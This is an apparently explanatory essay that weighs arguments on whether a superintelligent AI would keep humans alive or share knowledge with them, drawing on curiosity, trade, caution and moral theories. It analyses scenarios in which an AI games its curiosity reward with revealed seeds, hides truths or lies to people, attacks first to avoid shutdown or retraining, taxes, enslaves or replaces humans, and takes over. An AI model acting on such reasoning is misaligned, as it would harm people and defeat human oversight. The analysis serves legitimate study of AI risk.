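Yudkowsky raised this problem with Schmidhuber in 2009, during the questions after a talk at the Singularity Summit. He and Soares describe it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that an AI could get some compression progress by keeping humans around to produce science and art. But they think it could get far more from a machine that generates complicated data from a simple secret and then reveals the secret.

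A pseudo-random generator is such a machine. It expands a short number, called a seed, into a long string of bits that looks random to anyone who doesn't have the seed. Suppose the seed is 128 bits long and the string is a million. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, which is far too many to try, so the AI has to store the string at its full length. Then the machine reveals the seed. The AI can now describe the whole string with 128 bits and the generator's program, which it needs to store only once. Leaving the program aside, it earns:

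1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits

It earned a reward of 300 for the harbour, and it can repeat the trick with a new seed any number of times without the reward shrinking.

Figures from Schmidhuber's own paper show that people would compete poorly with other sources of reward. He puts a human lifetime at about three billion seconds and the brain's sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second, or 300 trillion bits in total. If an AI recorded everything that one person ever saw, heard and felt, and somehow compressed it to nothing, its reward would be a one-time gain of 300 trillion bits. A processor that generated ten billion pseudo-random bits per second would produce as many in a little over eight hours.

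The formula does not distinguish a law of nature from a revealed seed, because both are short programs that reproduce long data. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random, although a very short program computes all of them. He also offers a version of the formula that counts computing time, but it hardly helps, because doubling the time adds only one bit to the penalty. A computation of a billion steps therefore has a penalty of about 30 bits out of the million.

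Most people would call this cheating, since each new seed teaches the AI nothing about anything else. A designer could prevent it by changing the formula to reward only rules that also help explain observations from other sources, but the AI might find another trick. Alexander suspects that for most formal definitions of curiosity, something humans find very boring would score higher than anything they find interesting.

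Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI's solution to the result of a breeding experiment. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some began eating larvae, whereas a hopeful observer might have expected them to eat less. The beetles are only an analogy, because breeding involves no planning, but they illustrate how a process can meet a target in a way that nobody would have chosen.

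The seed objection is very strong against an AI that wants only to maximise compression progress. Schmidhuber's paper mostly describes a less extreme agent, whose curiosity adds to rewards from outside and helps it solve the problems people give it when those rewards are rare. This agent would lose outside rewards if it spent all its time on seeds, but its treatment of humans would depend largely on what those rewards were for.

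### Being interesting is not the same as being safe

Even if nothing interested the AI more than people, they might not benefit from its attention. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI might keep people in tanks, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but they returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

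A curious superintelligence might not need people once it had examined enough of them. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand and then simulate people, perhaps as crudely as a city-building game simulates its citizens. Or it might find that the most complex thing about humans was how their fingerprints form, and grow fingers in vats to study that.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI could value its own history without leaving anyone alive and free. It could preserve human brains, or keep a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting.

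The objection about the tanks has a reasonable reply, though the one about the digital file does not. Captivity changes behaviour, so a zoologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live has to watch wild ones. Similarly, Musk's AI wants to see how humanity develops, which it could not learn from people in tanks. It might learn this from a sufficiently accurate simulation, so the reply works only if studying real people takes fewer resources or gives more accurate results than simulating them. The reply also assumes that the AI is interested in whole societies. If it were interested only in human biology, it could study captive people, just as a biochemist can study the blood of captive chimpanzees.

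Rules about consent and cruelty usually protect the subjects of human research. Researchers follow these rules because they, or the people who fund and supervise them, care about the subjects. An AI that was only curious would lack that concern.

### Whether an AI would be curious in this way

The forecast also assumes that a superintelligence would value curiosity for its own sake, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. Chess programs win without anything like a human player's drive to win, and an AI might similarly test hypotheses and learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination.

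Developers who try to train an AI to be curious for its own sake can only reward behaviour that looks curious. Alexander imagines an AI that finds lost Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity its makers devise. It might still be curious only about things that already exist, and could then forbid people to have children because children would complicate the world it was trying to understand. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, since its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop.

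xAI's chatbot Grok shows how hard it is to specify even a simple attitude to truth. According to If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Because this was a written instruction rather than a trained drive, it is weak evidence about what training could achieve, but it does show that a request for frankness can have unwanted results.

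Schmidhuber doesn't assume that every AI will be curious either. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. He expects competition for physical resources to determine which goals spread. If so, curiosity would persist only if curious AIs competed successfully for those resources.

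### From seeking the truth to telling it

An AI could be devoted to finding the truth and still keep it to itself, or lie. Patel told Musk he was worried that AIs would earn rewards in training by falsely claiming to have solved a problem, and Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier". Patel then asked whether an AI could lie to humans while being correct about the laws of physics. Musk answered that it must at least know what is physically real, or the things it designs won't work. Patel pointed out that an AI could still fool people about what it had done. Musk replied that humans fool each other all the time, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

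An AI rewarded only for compression progress would gain nothing from telling anyone what it learned. When Schmidhuber applies his theory to artists, he separates the pleasure of finding a new pattern from the praise and money that some artists also want from an audience. An AI driven only by curiosity would have only the first of these motives. Human scientists publish for several reasons, including reputation and a wish to be useful, and an AI might have none of them.

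The reason Musk gives for an AI to keep people alive is also a reason not to tell them much. If the AI wants to see how humanity develops by itself, teaching people advanced physics would change what it wants to observe. And if it wants to see how they react to new ideas, it could learn as much from their reactions to false ideas as to true ones.

### The best case for sharing

A better argument is that the AI might get something back. Giving knowledge away doesn't use it up, so an AI that explains a proof to a million people still has the proof. If humans could then help the AI learn even slightly more, it would seem to gain by telling them.

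Sharing knowledge would use so little of a superintelligence's resources that a small motive would be enough. It would still need some motive, because Yudkowsky's remark about Arnault applies here too, and people do not hand out everything they could easily spare. The case for sharing therefore depends on finding at least one thing that informed humans could give a superintelligence.

One possible reason for a superintelligent AI to share what it learns is to have its ideas criticised. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and others try to refute them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories on his island and writing papers full of correct results. Popper thought this would still fall short of science, because Crusoe had nobody else to check his work or correct the prejudices of his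 particular history. The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper's ideas in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that there will always be errors left to find, however much anyone knows. If so, even a superintelligence would have a use for critics, and it would need to share its ideas with them.

A critic can find mistakes an AI missed without being as clever as the AI. Suppose an AI makes a million mistakes and catches 99 per cent of them, leaving 10,000. An exact copy would probably miss the same ones, because it would have the same blind spots. If people noticed only one in a hundred of the remaining mistakes, they would still find 100.

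But the AI could build critics that were not exact copies. In 1997, Schmidhuber programmed two modules that proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, so that each gained when the other predicted wrongly. Suppose a superintelligence built critics with different designs and training, and each caught half of the mistakes the previous ones had missed. After seven critics, about 78 of the 10,000 mistakes would remain, and people who noticed one in a hundred would find fewer than one on average. The AI could also use experiments to check its answers to questions about the physical world.

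Those seven critics would have to be independent, and the AI might not be able to tell whether they were. It would have designed them all, and its blind spots could affect its idea of what a different mind looks like. Evolution and human history shaped people without its help. But if the AI had learned to think from human writing, as language models do, it might share many human errors, and people would be worse critics of it than you would expect from their separate origin.

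Sharing knowledge with people also carries a risk, because they could use it to interfere. People who check a reactor's design, for example, also learn how to build one. The problem is worst for knowledge of how the AI itself works. A mistake there could distort everything else it believed, so outside criticism would be especially valuable, but the same knowledge could help people switch it off, change its goals or build a rival. I. J. Good hoped a machine would tell people how to control it, but curiosity gives it little reason to do so.

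### Whether teaching would make people more interesting

Humans might also offer new ideas. People who understood what the AI already knew would waste less time rediscovering it, and might develop it in ways the AI had not considered. In Schmidhuber's terms, their work would contain new regularities, so the AI would take longer to get bored with humans.

The opposing worry is that people taught by a superintelligent AI would think too much like it. The futurist John Smart made a related argument in 2012 as part of his transcension hypothesis, which tries to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. He proposes that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing instead of spreading through space. They end up in something like a black hole, where they may eventually merge with others. Each would have more to offer the others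 if it had developed in its own way. Smart suggests that mature civilisations might consider it wrong to send messages to others, because the civilisations that received them would become more alike.

The hypothesis is mostly speculation, and nobody has observed a civilisation doing any of this. But its point about messages doesn't depend on black holes. Teaching people makes their ideas less independent of the AI's own, so an AI that values people as an independent source of ideas has a reason to stay silent other than indifference or fear.

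However, Smart was considering one-way messages between distant stars. An AI on Earth could have a conversation, notice when people started repeating its ideas, and change what it taught them. It could also teach some groups and leave others alone to find out which produced more.

Teaching people what is already known saves them from rediscovering it but may make them less original, as the career of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan illustrates. He taught himself in India, largely from one old book of results, and spent much effort rediscovering theorems that Europeans already knew, but he also found many that nobody knew. His Cambridge colleague G. H. Hardy wrote that an earlier education might have made Ramanujan a greater mathematician but a less original one, and that the loss might have outweighed the gain. Hardy later dismissed this as sentimental nonsense. A curious AI would have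 to decide which of Hardy's opinions was right, and the answer might differ between subjects.

### What the argument needs

These considerations fit into one comparison. Let *V*₁ be the value to the AI of what people would contribute if it told them something, and *V*₀ the value of what they would contribute if it did not. Let *c* be the cost of explaining it, and *r* the loss the AI expects from human interference as a result. A purely curious AI would tell them when

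*V*₁ − *V*₀ > *c* + *r*

Being interesting raises *V*₀ as well as *V*₁, so it is not enough to make the AI speak. For the AI to share what it knows, the argument needs all of these premises:

- The AI values new knowledge for its own sake, or needs it for something else, and still has a lot to learn.
- People can supply criticism or ideas that the AI could not get more cheaply from other AIs, experiments or simulations.
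- They supply more of this when they know what the AI knows, even after allowing for the independence they lose.
- Accurate information makes them more useful than silence or selected falsehoods would.
- The gain is larger than the risk that they will use the knowledge against the AI.

The second premise is the hardest to defend for an AI that far exceeds people at everything. It is easier to defend for an AI that is only somewhat ahead, while people still run most laboratories and know things nobody has written down. Whether the last premise holds depends on the subject. A theorem about prime numbers would usually carry little risk, and mathematicians might do something unexpected with it, so even a cautious AI could have reason to publish it. It would have much less reason to publish a method for changing its own goals.

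## The view that cooperating with humans would serve its own interests

On this view, a superintelligent AI would treat humans well only because that got it more of what it wanted. A curious AI would deal with people to learn from them. An AI that wanted to make paperclips or find prime numbers might deal with them for the copper they mine or the machines they repair. Some economists and legal scholars think such dealings could keep humans alive even if the AI gave their welfare no weight. Other writers add that the AI might not be the most powerful thing in existence, and might later regret having treated weaker creatures badly.

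An AI that cooperated out of self-interest would share knowledge mainly in exchange for things it wanted. If it sold a vaccine formula, however, the buyers could copy it, so the AI might be able to sell it only once. It would therefore have a reason to withhold anything it hoped to sell later, and it might prefer to supply the vaccine and keep the formula secret.

### Trade with someone who is better at everything

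The economic argument starts from comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than anyone else does. Suppose an AI can spend an hour making either engineering designs or copper, and so can a human:

| | Designs per hour | Tonnes of copper per hour | Designs given up per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Human | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

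The AI mines copper 1,000 times as fast as the human and draws designs 100,000 times as fast. But in the time it takes to mine a tonne, the AI could draw a whole design, while the human could draw only a hundredth of one. Both therefore gain from trade at any rate between 0.01 and 1 design a tonne. Below 0.01 the human would do better to draw designs, and above 1 the AI would do better to mine its own copper. At a rate of 0.1, a human who mines for an hour gets a tenth of a design, ten times what they could have drawn in that time. The AI can trade an hour's worth of designs for 10,000 tonnes of copper, when it could have mined only 1,000.

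Making the AI ten times faster at both jobs wouldn't change this, because it would still give up one design to produce a tonne. But as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out, the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. At a price of 0.011, the human earns only a tenth more than by working alone, and that isn't guaranteed to buy enough food.

The theory also compares trading only with being left alone. The LessWrong post *Comparative advantage and AI* argues that one side might gain even more by killing the other and taking its goods. Suppose the energy, land and materials that keep one human alive could run a second copy of the AI. Even at the lowest price the human would accept, an hour of human mining saves the AI at most 0.99 designs. The copy would make 1,000 designs in that hour, so the AI would gain about a thousand times more by replacing the human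 than by trading with them.

Trading with a human would serve the AI better than running another copy of itself only if the human uses less than about a thousandth of the power the copy needs. A human body runs on 100 watts, so the copy would have to draw more than 100 kilowatts. That threshold would be much higher if the energy used for food and heating were included.

Whether the AI would cooperate therefore depends largely on what it is short of. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and does everything better than people, including looking after its own servers. If it is short of chips, any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. Humans don't run on chips, so it would hire them for the repairs and give them energy or vaccine formulas in return. If it is short of energy,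 it would have a strong incentive to seize the power stations and let people starve, because they use energy it needs.

Greater intelligence wouldn't by itself end a trade based on a shortage of chips. But the AI would try to end the shortage by making more chips, which would require energy and minerals.

### When a selfish AI would steal, tax or trade

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first released in November 2025), the economist Henry Thompson uses a series of games to work out how a selfish AI would treat people. The AI he models wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare no weight, and needs zinc that humans own.

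An AI that wants zinc will buy it rather than steal it if a government can punish theft and doing so would harm people less than tolerating it, because the AI then expects to be punished. If punishment would harm people more than the theft, the AI won't believe the threat and will steal the zinc.

Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong for anyone to punish. If several such AIs control different territories, people can leave a greedy one, so a patient AI "skims", taking little enough that they stay. If one AI controls everything, nobody can leave, but the AI's income depends on how much people produce. If it takes everything this year, people will have little reason to mine zinc next year.

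Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, and *s* what it gets each year afterwards from people who have stopped trying. Let *T* be the yearly income from a moderate tax. The AI's patience is *δ*, the value it puts today on one unit of zinc that will arrive in a year. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) to it, and stealing for ever is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

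*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If stealing from people yields 100 units of zinc in the first year and 10 in each later year, and taxing them yields 40 every year, an AI does at least as well by taxing when *δ*, the value it places on next year's zinc relative to this year's, is at least two-thirds. An AI that values next year's zinc at 70 per cent of this year's will therefore tax people, while one that values it at 60 per cent will steal from them.

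Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, so that they won't seek power or resist shutdown. He warns that a short-term focus could make a powerful AI more predatory.

An AI that gets its income by taxing people has some reason to look after them. It might commit to a fixed tax rate, since people invest more when they expect to keep part of the proceeds. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education if this increased what it could extract from them in the long run. This would give the AI a reason to teach people what makes them more productive, but not how to manage without it.

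In Thompson's hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc, so it has no future income to protect. People can still protect themselves by mining only what they need, because the AI cannot steal zinc still in the ground. Robbing them would then bring in almost nothing, so the AI either ignores them or pays in advance for zinc they promise to mine. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 40, it will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. People keep their promise because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

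Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient.

That conclusion depends on the choices he gives the AI. He assumes that it will go on wanting what humans produce, and he defends this with comparative advantage, since its computing power would have better uses than making zinc. His AI can't remove people and use their land and energy itself. If it could, patience might lead it to do so. Suppose it could spend 500 units now on machines that would replace people and bring in 60 a year from next year, instead of the 40 it gets by taxing them. An AI with a *δ* of 0.9 would value the extra income at 180 and go on taxing. With a *δ* of 0.97, it would value that income at about 647 and buy the machines.

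Withholding output also works less well outside the model. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, whereas real people would have to hold back together while some of them were tempted to make a private deal. In the one-chance game, the AI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it cannot force them to work, whereas slave owners have been able to demand harvests that did not yet exist.

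Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He applies the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can solve such problems by bargaining if bargaining is easy enough. Humans could pay the AI to pollute less, and they would be willing to offer more if the damage were worse.

Worse damage wouldn't give people more to offer, however, and it is hard to bribe an AI that needs nothing they have. They would have to offer something it still slightly wanted, such as a promise not to interfere, and it would have to value that more than whatever it gave up by cleaning up. *Comparative advantage and AI* suggests that people without leverage might get no better offer than a painless death if they don't fight back. A bribe could also teach the AI to threaten harm it would not otherwise have done.

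### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

Most of Thompson's cases involve an AI that no court could restrain. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on AIs in a wide range around human ability, which might lose a war with humanity. The law treats such an AI as its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing goals of its own will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and the government would back the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

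They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, and ignoring means getting on with one's own affairs.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI would both be better off at peace than at war, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side ignores it, attacking gives it a payoff of 5,000, compared with 3,000 for peace. If the other side attacks, fighting back gives it 1,000, compared with nothing for doing nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players attack each other and get 1,000 each.

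A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough either. Humans would lose something every time they honoured it, so the AI would expect them to stop.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Companies already have these rights. An AI could then promise a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce even a bargain that large. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. If it couldn't sue, people could destroy it with impunity, so their offers would be closer to threats.

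In their example, each deal earns each side 3 units. A successful surprise attack earns 5,000, but it also ends the trading for good. After 1,667 deals, trade has earned each side more than the attack would have.

Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of this calculation, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. That is true only for very patient traders. If each deal is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. For anyone less patient, no number of deals is enough. A 1 in 1,667 chance that each deal will be the last has the same effect as a *δ* of 0.9994. At one deal a day, trade would have a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, and people who expect AI to outgrow them soon might think the real chance is higher.

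They acknowledge that the game must have no fixed end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would plan to attack then. That would give each a reason to attack one deal earlier, and so on back to the first deal.

Even with rights, patient traders would still be in danger, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better only when the other side is more likely than not to trade too. If peace is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. The rights therefore have to be valuable, and each side has to believe that the other will respect them.

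Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade promotes peace. Hindus and Muslims clash less today in cities where they have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but AIs, unlike the people in these studies, could copy themselves a million times and take over the other side's work. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, partly because a sudden gain in power could upset the balance. They accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI that could reliably overpower humanity and needed nothing from it.

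### Ants, servants and chickens

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) thinks they are wrong about why we don't, because ants could do useful work such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops or looking for smoke inside walls. By her estimate, a colony of a million eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria.

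She argues that people don't hire ants because they cannot tell them what the job is or what they would get in return. If people could, they might offer ants honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, and both sides would gain. An AI could easily make people an offer like that without explaining its deepest ideas.

Grace's explanation removes one obstacle to trade, but she concedes that there may be another. Ants can do things that humans can't, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything humans can. People would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. They could still offer to get out of its way, which would be worth something if killing them would take effort. But that is a poor bargaining position, because the offer's value depends on how much trouble they could cause.

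The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, thinks people are already making themselves useful to AI. Without being forced, they build server farms and power stations, mine rare earths and work late to make AI more capable. If an AI decided to make humans its servants while letting them believe that it served them, he writes, its instructions would match what people are doing now. Like Schmidhuber, he expects AI to prefer space, and he thinks Earth offers a machine little apart from humans and the materials they extract.

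Stock also describes how easily an AI could get rid of people if it tired of them. It could wait a century while they handed over their transport, factories, food and power to machines, and then switch itself off. This scenario weakens his case, because people would spend that century training robots to do their jobs. Humans are valuable to AI today largely because they do work that will make it need them less.

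Yudkowsky and Soares think the question should start with the AI's goals, not with reasons it might value humans. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Such an AI could do better than keep humans as they are, even though humans are symmetrical and make many wheels. It could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or into a better wheel factory. Even if only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources.

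*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds some evidence from narrow tasks. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone, and doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself.

A human partner can make a chess AI play worse, but comparative advantage doesn't require humans to be good partners. In the copper example, the human produces very little by the AI's standards, and both sides still gain from trading. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on the claim that the AI could get more from the resources that keep people alive by using them itself. That is plausible for a superintelligence that can build whatever it likes, but much less plausible for an AI that still relies on human factories.

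Their best example is how people treat animals that remain useful. Nobody has found a cheaper way to make eggs than keeping hens, so there are billions of hens, and many of them live in dreadful conditions. Farmers have bred some chickens to grow so much breast meat that they cannot walk. Cattle are not allowed to choose their mates, and companies are trying to make beef without cattle. Some farm animals live better, partly because some people care about the animals as well as what they produce.

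Thompson's rational slave owner has no reason to be cruel for the sake of it, but neither do the owners of battery hens, and the hens still suffer. The owner in his model has a reason to protect people's output, but has a reason to protect the people themselves only as far as their output depends on how they live. Somebody too old or ill to work would use resources without producing any.

### The argument from caution

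An AI with no use at all for humans might still spare them to be on the safe side. In 2023, James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter to future AIs that made this case. Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended it, hoping that it would find its way into the data on which developers train AI. The letter assumes that its reader neither loves nor hates people, and appeals to its self-interest:

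- The AI might be living in a simulation that somebody built to see what it would do once it thought it had won.
- Another AI, one that shares human values, might be hiding from it.
- Aliens might decide whether to trust it by looking at how it treated the people on Earth.
- It might one day need protection from its own creations. Because no signal travels faster than light, it couldn't closely control agents it sent to distant stars, and it would be safer if they followed a norm of sparing their creators.
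- It might discover a reason to want humans later, and keeping them could cost less than bringing them back.

The argument rests on how little a very powerful AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight, which is 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If the AI stood to lose everything as punishment for killing humans, even a one in 2.2 billion chance of being punished would make that light worth giving up, and the AI would find it hard to be that certain that nobody was watching. Similarly, Bernard Arnault might well pay $77, about the same share of his wealth, to insure his whole fortune, even if he wouldn't give that sum away.

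This calculation counts only the watchers who would punish cruelty. Others might prefer an AI that made full use of the Sun, or might regard humans as a pest that a responsible AI would have got rid of. Pascal's wager has the same weakness. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God in case God exists, but a different god might punish that belief. The AI would need to know how much likelier the kind watchers are than the unkind ones, and it has almost no evidence about either. One reason to expect kindness is that any watcher that fears something stronger than itself would benefit from a general rule that the strong spare the weak. But such a rule might protect only creatures above a certain level, as human laws against murder do.

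*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) makes a related argument to the people who build AI. It argues that humans have both moral and selfish reasons to build an AI that respects the norms of a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences carry the most weight in the universe. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists. It might consist of distant civilisations, the builders of a simulation, other superintelligences or a god. Its members might have come to share norms because advanced minds tend to want similar things or because they have reached agreements.

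The host might influence places it can't reach. Suppose the AI cares about something in the host's region, and the host treats that thing well or badly depending on how it predicts the AI will behave. If the AI knows this, it has a reason to behave as the host would like, even though the two never communicate. Chakrabarti's letter applies the same reasoning to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Humans who survived in another branch might do favours for the AI there if they concluded that it would have spared humans here.

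This protects anyone only if the AI cares about what happens in places it will never see and the distant party accurately predicts the AI's behaviour. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on LessWrong, identifies other assumptions that need better support, including that aliens are rational and want to expand, and that aliens and advanced AIs would come to think alike.

Even if there is a host, its norms might not favour humans. Bostrom says it may be wrong to build an AI that serves only human welfare, or to insist that human norms prevail at all costs. He also mentions that more powerful civilisations may have a larger say in the norms. Such a host could want the AI to treat humans decently without wanting humans to stay in charge.

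Caution gives an AI more reason to keep people alive than to tell them anything. The letter does ask the AI to explain why if it finds that creating conscious machines would be a terrible mistake, so that humans don't make that mistake themselves. If it believes that its values match theirs and still intends to replace them, the letter asks it to first discuss the matter at length with a representative group of them. Both requests would take a superintelligence little effort, but caution would give it a reason to comply only if it suspected that whoever was watching cared about explanations as well as survival.

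## The view that greater intelligence brings moral concern

Some philosophers think a superintelligence would spare humans out of moral concern, not only out of self-interested caution. They expect it to understand right and wrong better than any human does, just as it would understand physics better, and to act on that understanding. If they are right, nobody would need to bribe it or work out how to make it kind.

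The argument has four steps:

1. Some things are right or wrong, or irrational to want, whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would find out which things these are.
3. Knowing this would move it to act accordingly.
4. What it found would require concern for humans.

Writers on the subject argue mostly about the first three steps. They discuss the fourth much less, although human survival depends on it just as much.

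### Whether there is a moral truth to find

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted realism or leaned towards it, and 26 per cent leaned the other way.

Followers of Kant think reason limits what an agent can sensibly want. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will feel just as bad. If his preference is irrational, then some terminal goals are irrational, and turning the world into paperclips could be one of them. Bostrom replies that the man might still be extremely good at getting what he wants, and the argument for AI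 risk requires only this skill.

The essay from Oxford University Press suggests another way for goals to converge. In its search for knowledge, a superintelligence might discover a god or a cosmic purpose and abandon its old goals to serve it. There is no evidence that this would happen, but humans do not understand the universe well enough to rule it out.

If there are moral truths, it is natural to expect a superintelligence to be good at finding them. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that it could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. But many leading scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they had other reasons to oppose the Nazis, and two Nobel laureates in physics,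 Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported the Nazis. All of these people also had human emotions and a human upbringing, so their behavior cannot show how an intelligent being without either would act.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The usual argument for AI risk combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the claim about control, it means the general ability humans have, but more of it, while in the orthogonality thesis it means only skill at reaching a goal somebody has already set. A general intelligence can also ask whether a goal is worth having, as an adult does when letting a child win at chess.

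Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI risk expect such a program to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary, because a program that thought only about the board would have none of these ideas, while one that thought more widely could also question its goal. They still accept that a capable system without this wider understanding could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

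The mathematician Olle Häggström, who co-wrote the 2023 open letter to future AIs, defends the argument for AI risk. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligent Go program could consider moral ideas but says it might reject them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the promise has no effect on the game, and a superintelligence would see this. It would have to accept the moral idea only if "better" had a meaning that did not depend on its goals.

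He also explains why thinking about a terminal goal would rarely change it. An AI whose terminal goal is paperclips would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips it led to, so it would normally keep the goal it had. It would change its goal, however, if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, because the change would then lead to more paperclips.

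Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a goal that stays fixed whatever it learns about morality, and his opponents deny this. Müller and Cannon have found a real assumption in the risk argument, but they have not shown that it is false. Their program could assess whether winning at Go matters, but they do not explain what would make its conclusion outweigh its original goal.

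### Knowing what is right without caring

Häggström points out that moral realism alone would not make an AI good. The AI would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make the AI act on it. He calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they all hold.

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. In the 2020 survey, 41 per cent of the specialists leaned towards it and 45 per cent leaned against. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or accept that other motives can outweigh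 moral ones. Neither version guarantees that a superintelligence would act on its moral judgements.

Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not make people safe. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on the wrongness of cruelty and still be cruel without any qualms. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, perhaps because the professor uses the word "wrong" without really meaning it. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that condemned killing and then killed everyone, so their view does not rule out such an AI.

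An AI that didn't share human morality could still have a good reason to understand it. To predict people, it would need to know what they consider fair, when they feel guilty and what outrages them, much as a successful fraudster does. The orthogonality thesis allows an AI to understand ethics perfectly, and denies only that this understanding must determine what the AI wants. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to improve robot behaviour, reports that a language model showed an understanding of ethics and human intentions. It treats this as evidence against the thesis, but the thesis is consistent with such a finding.

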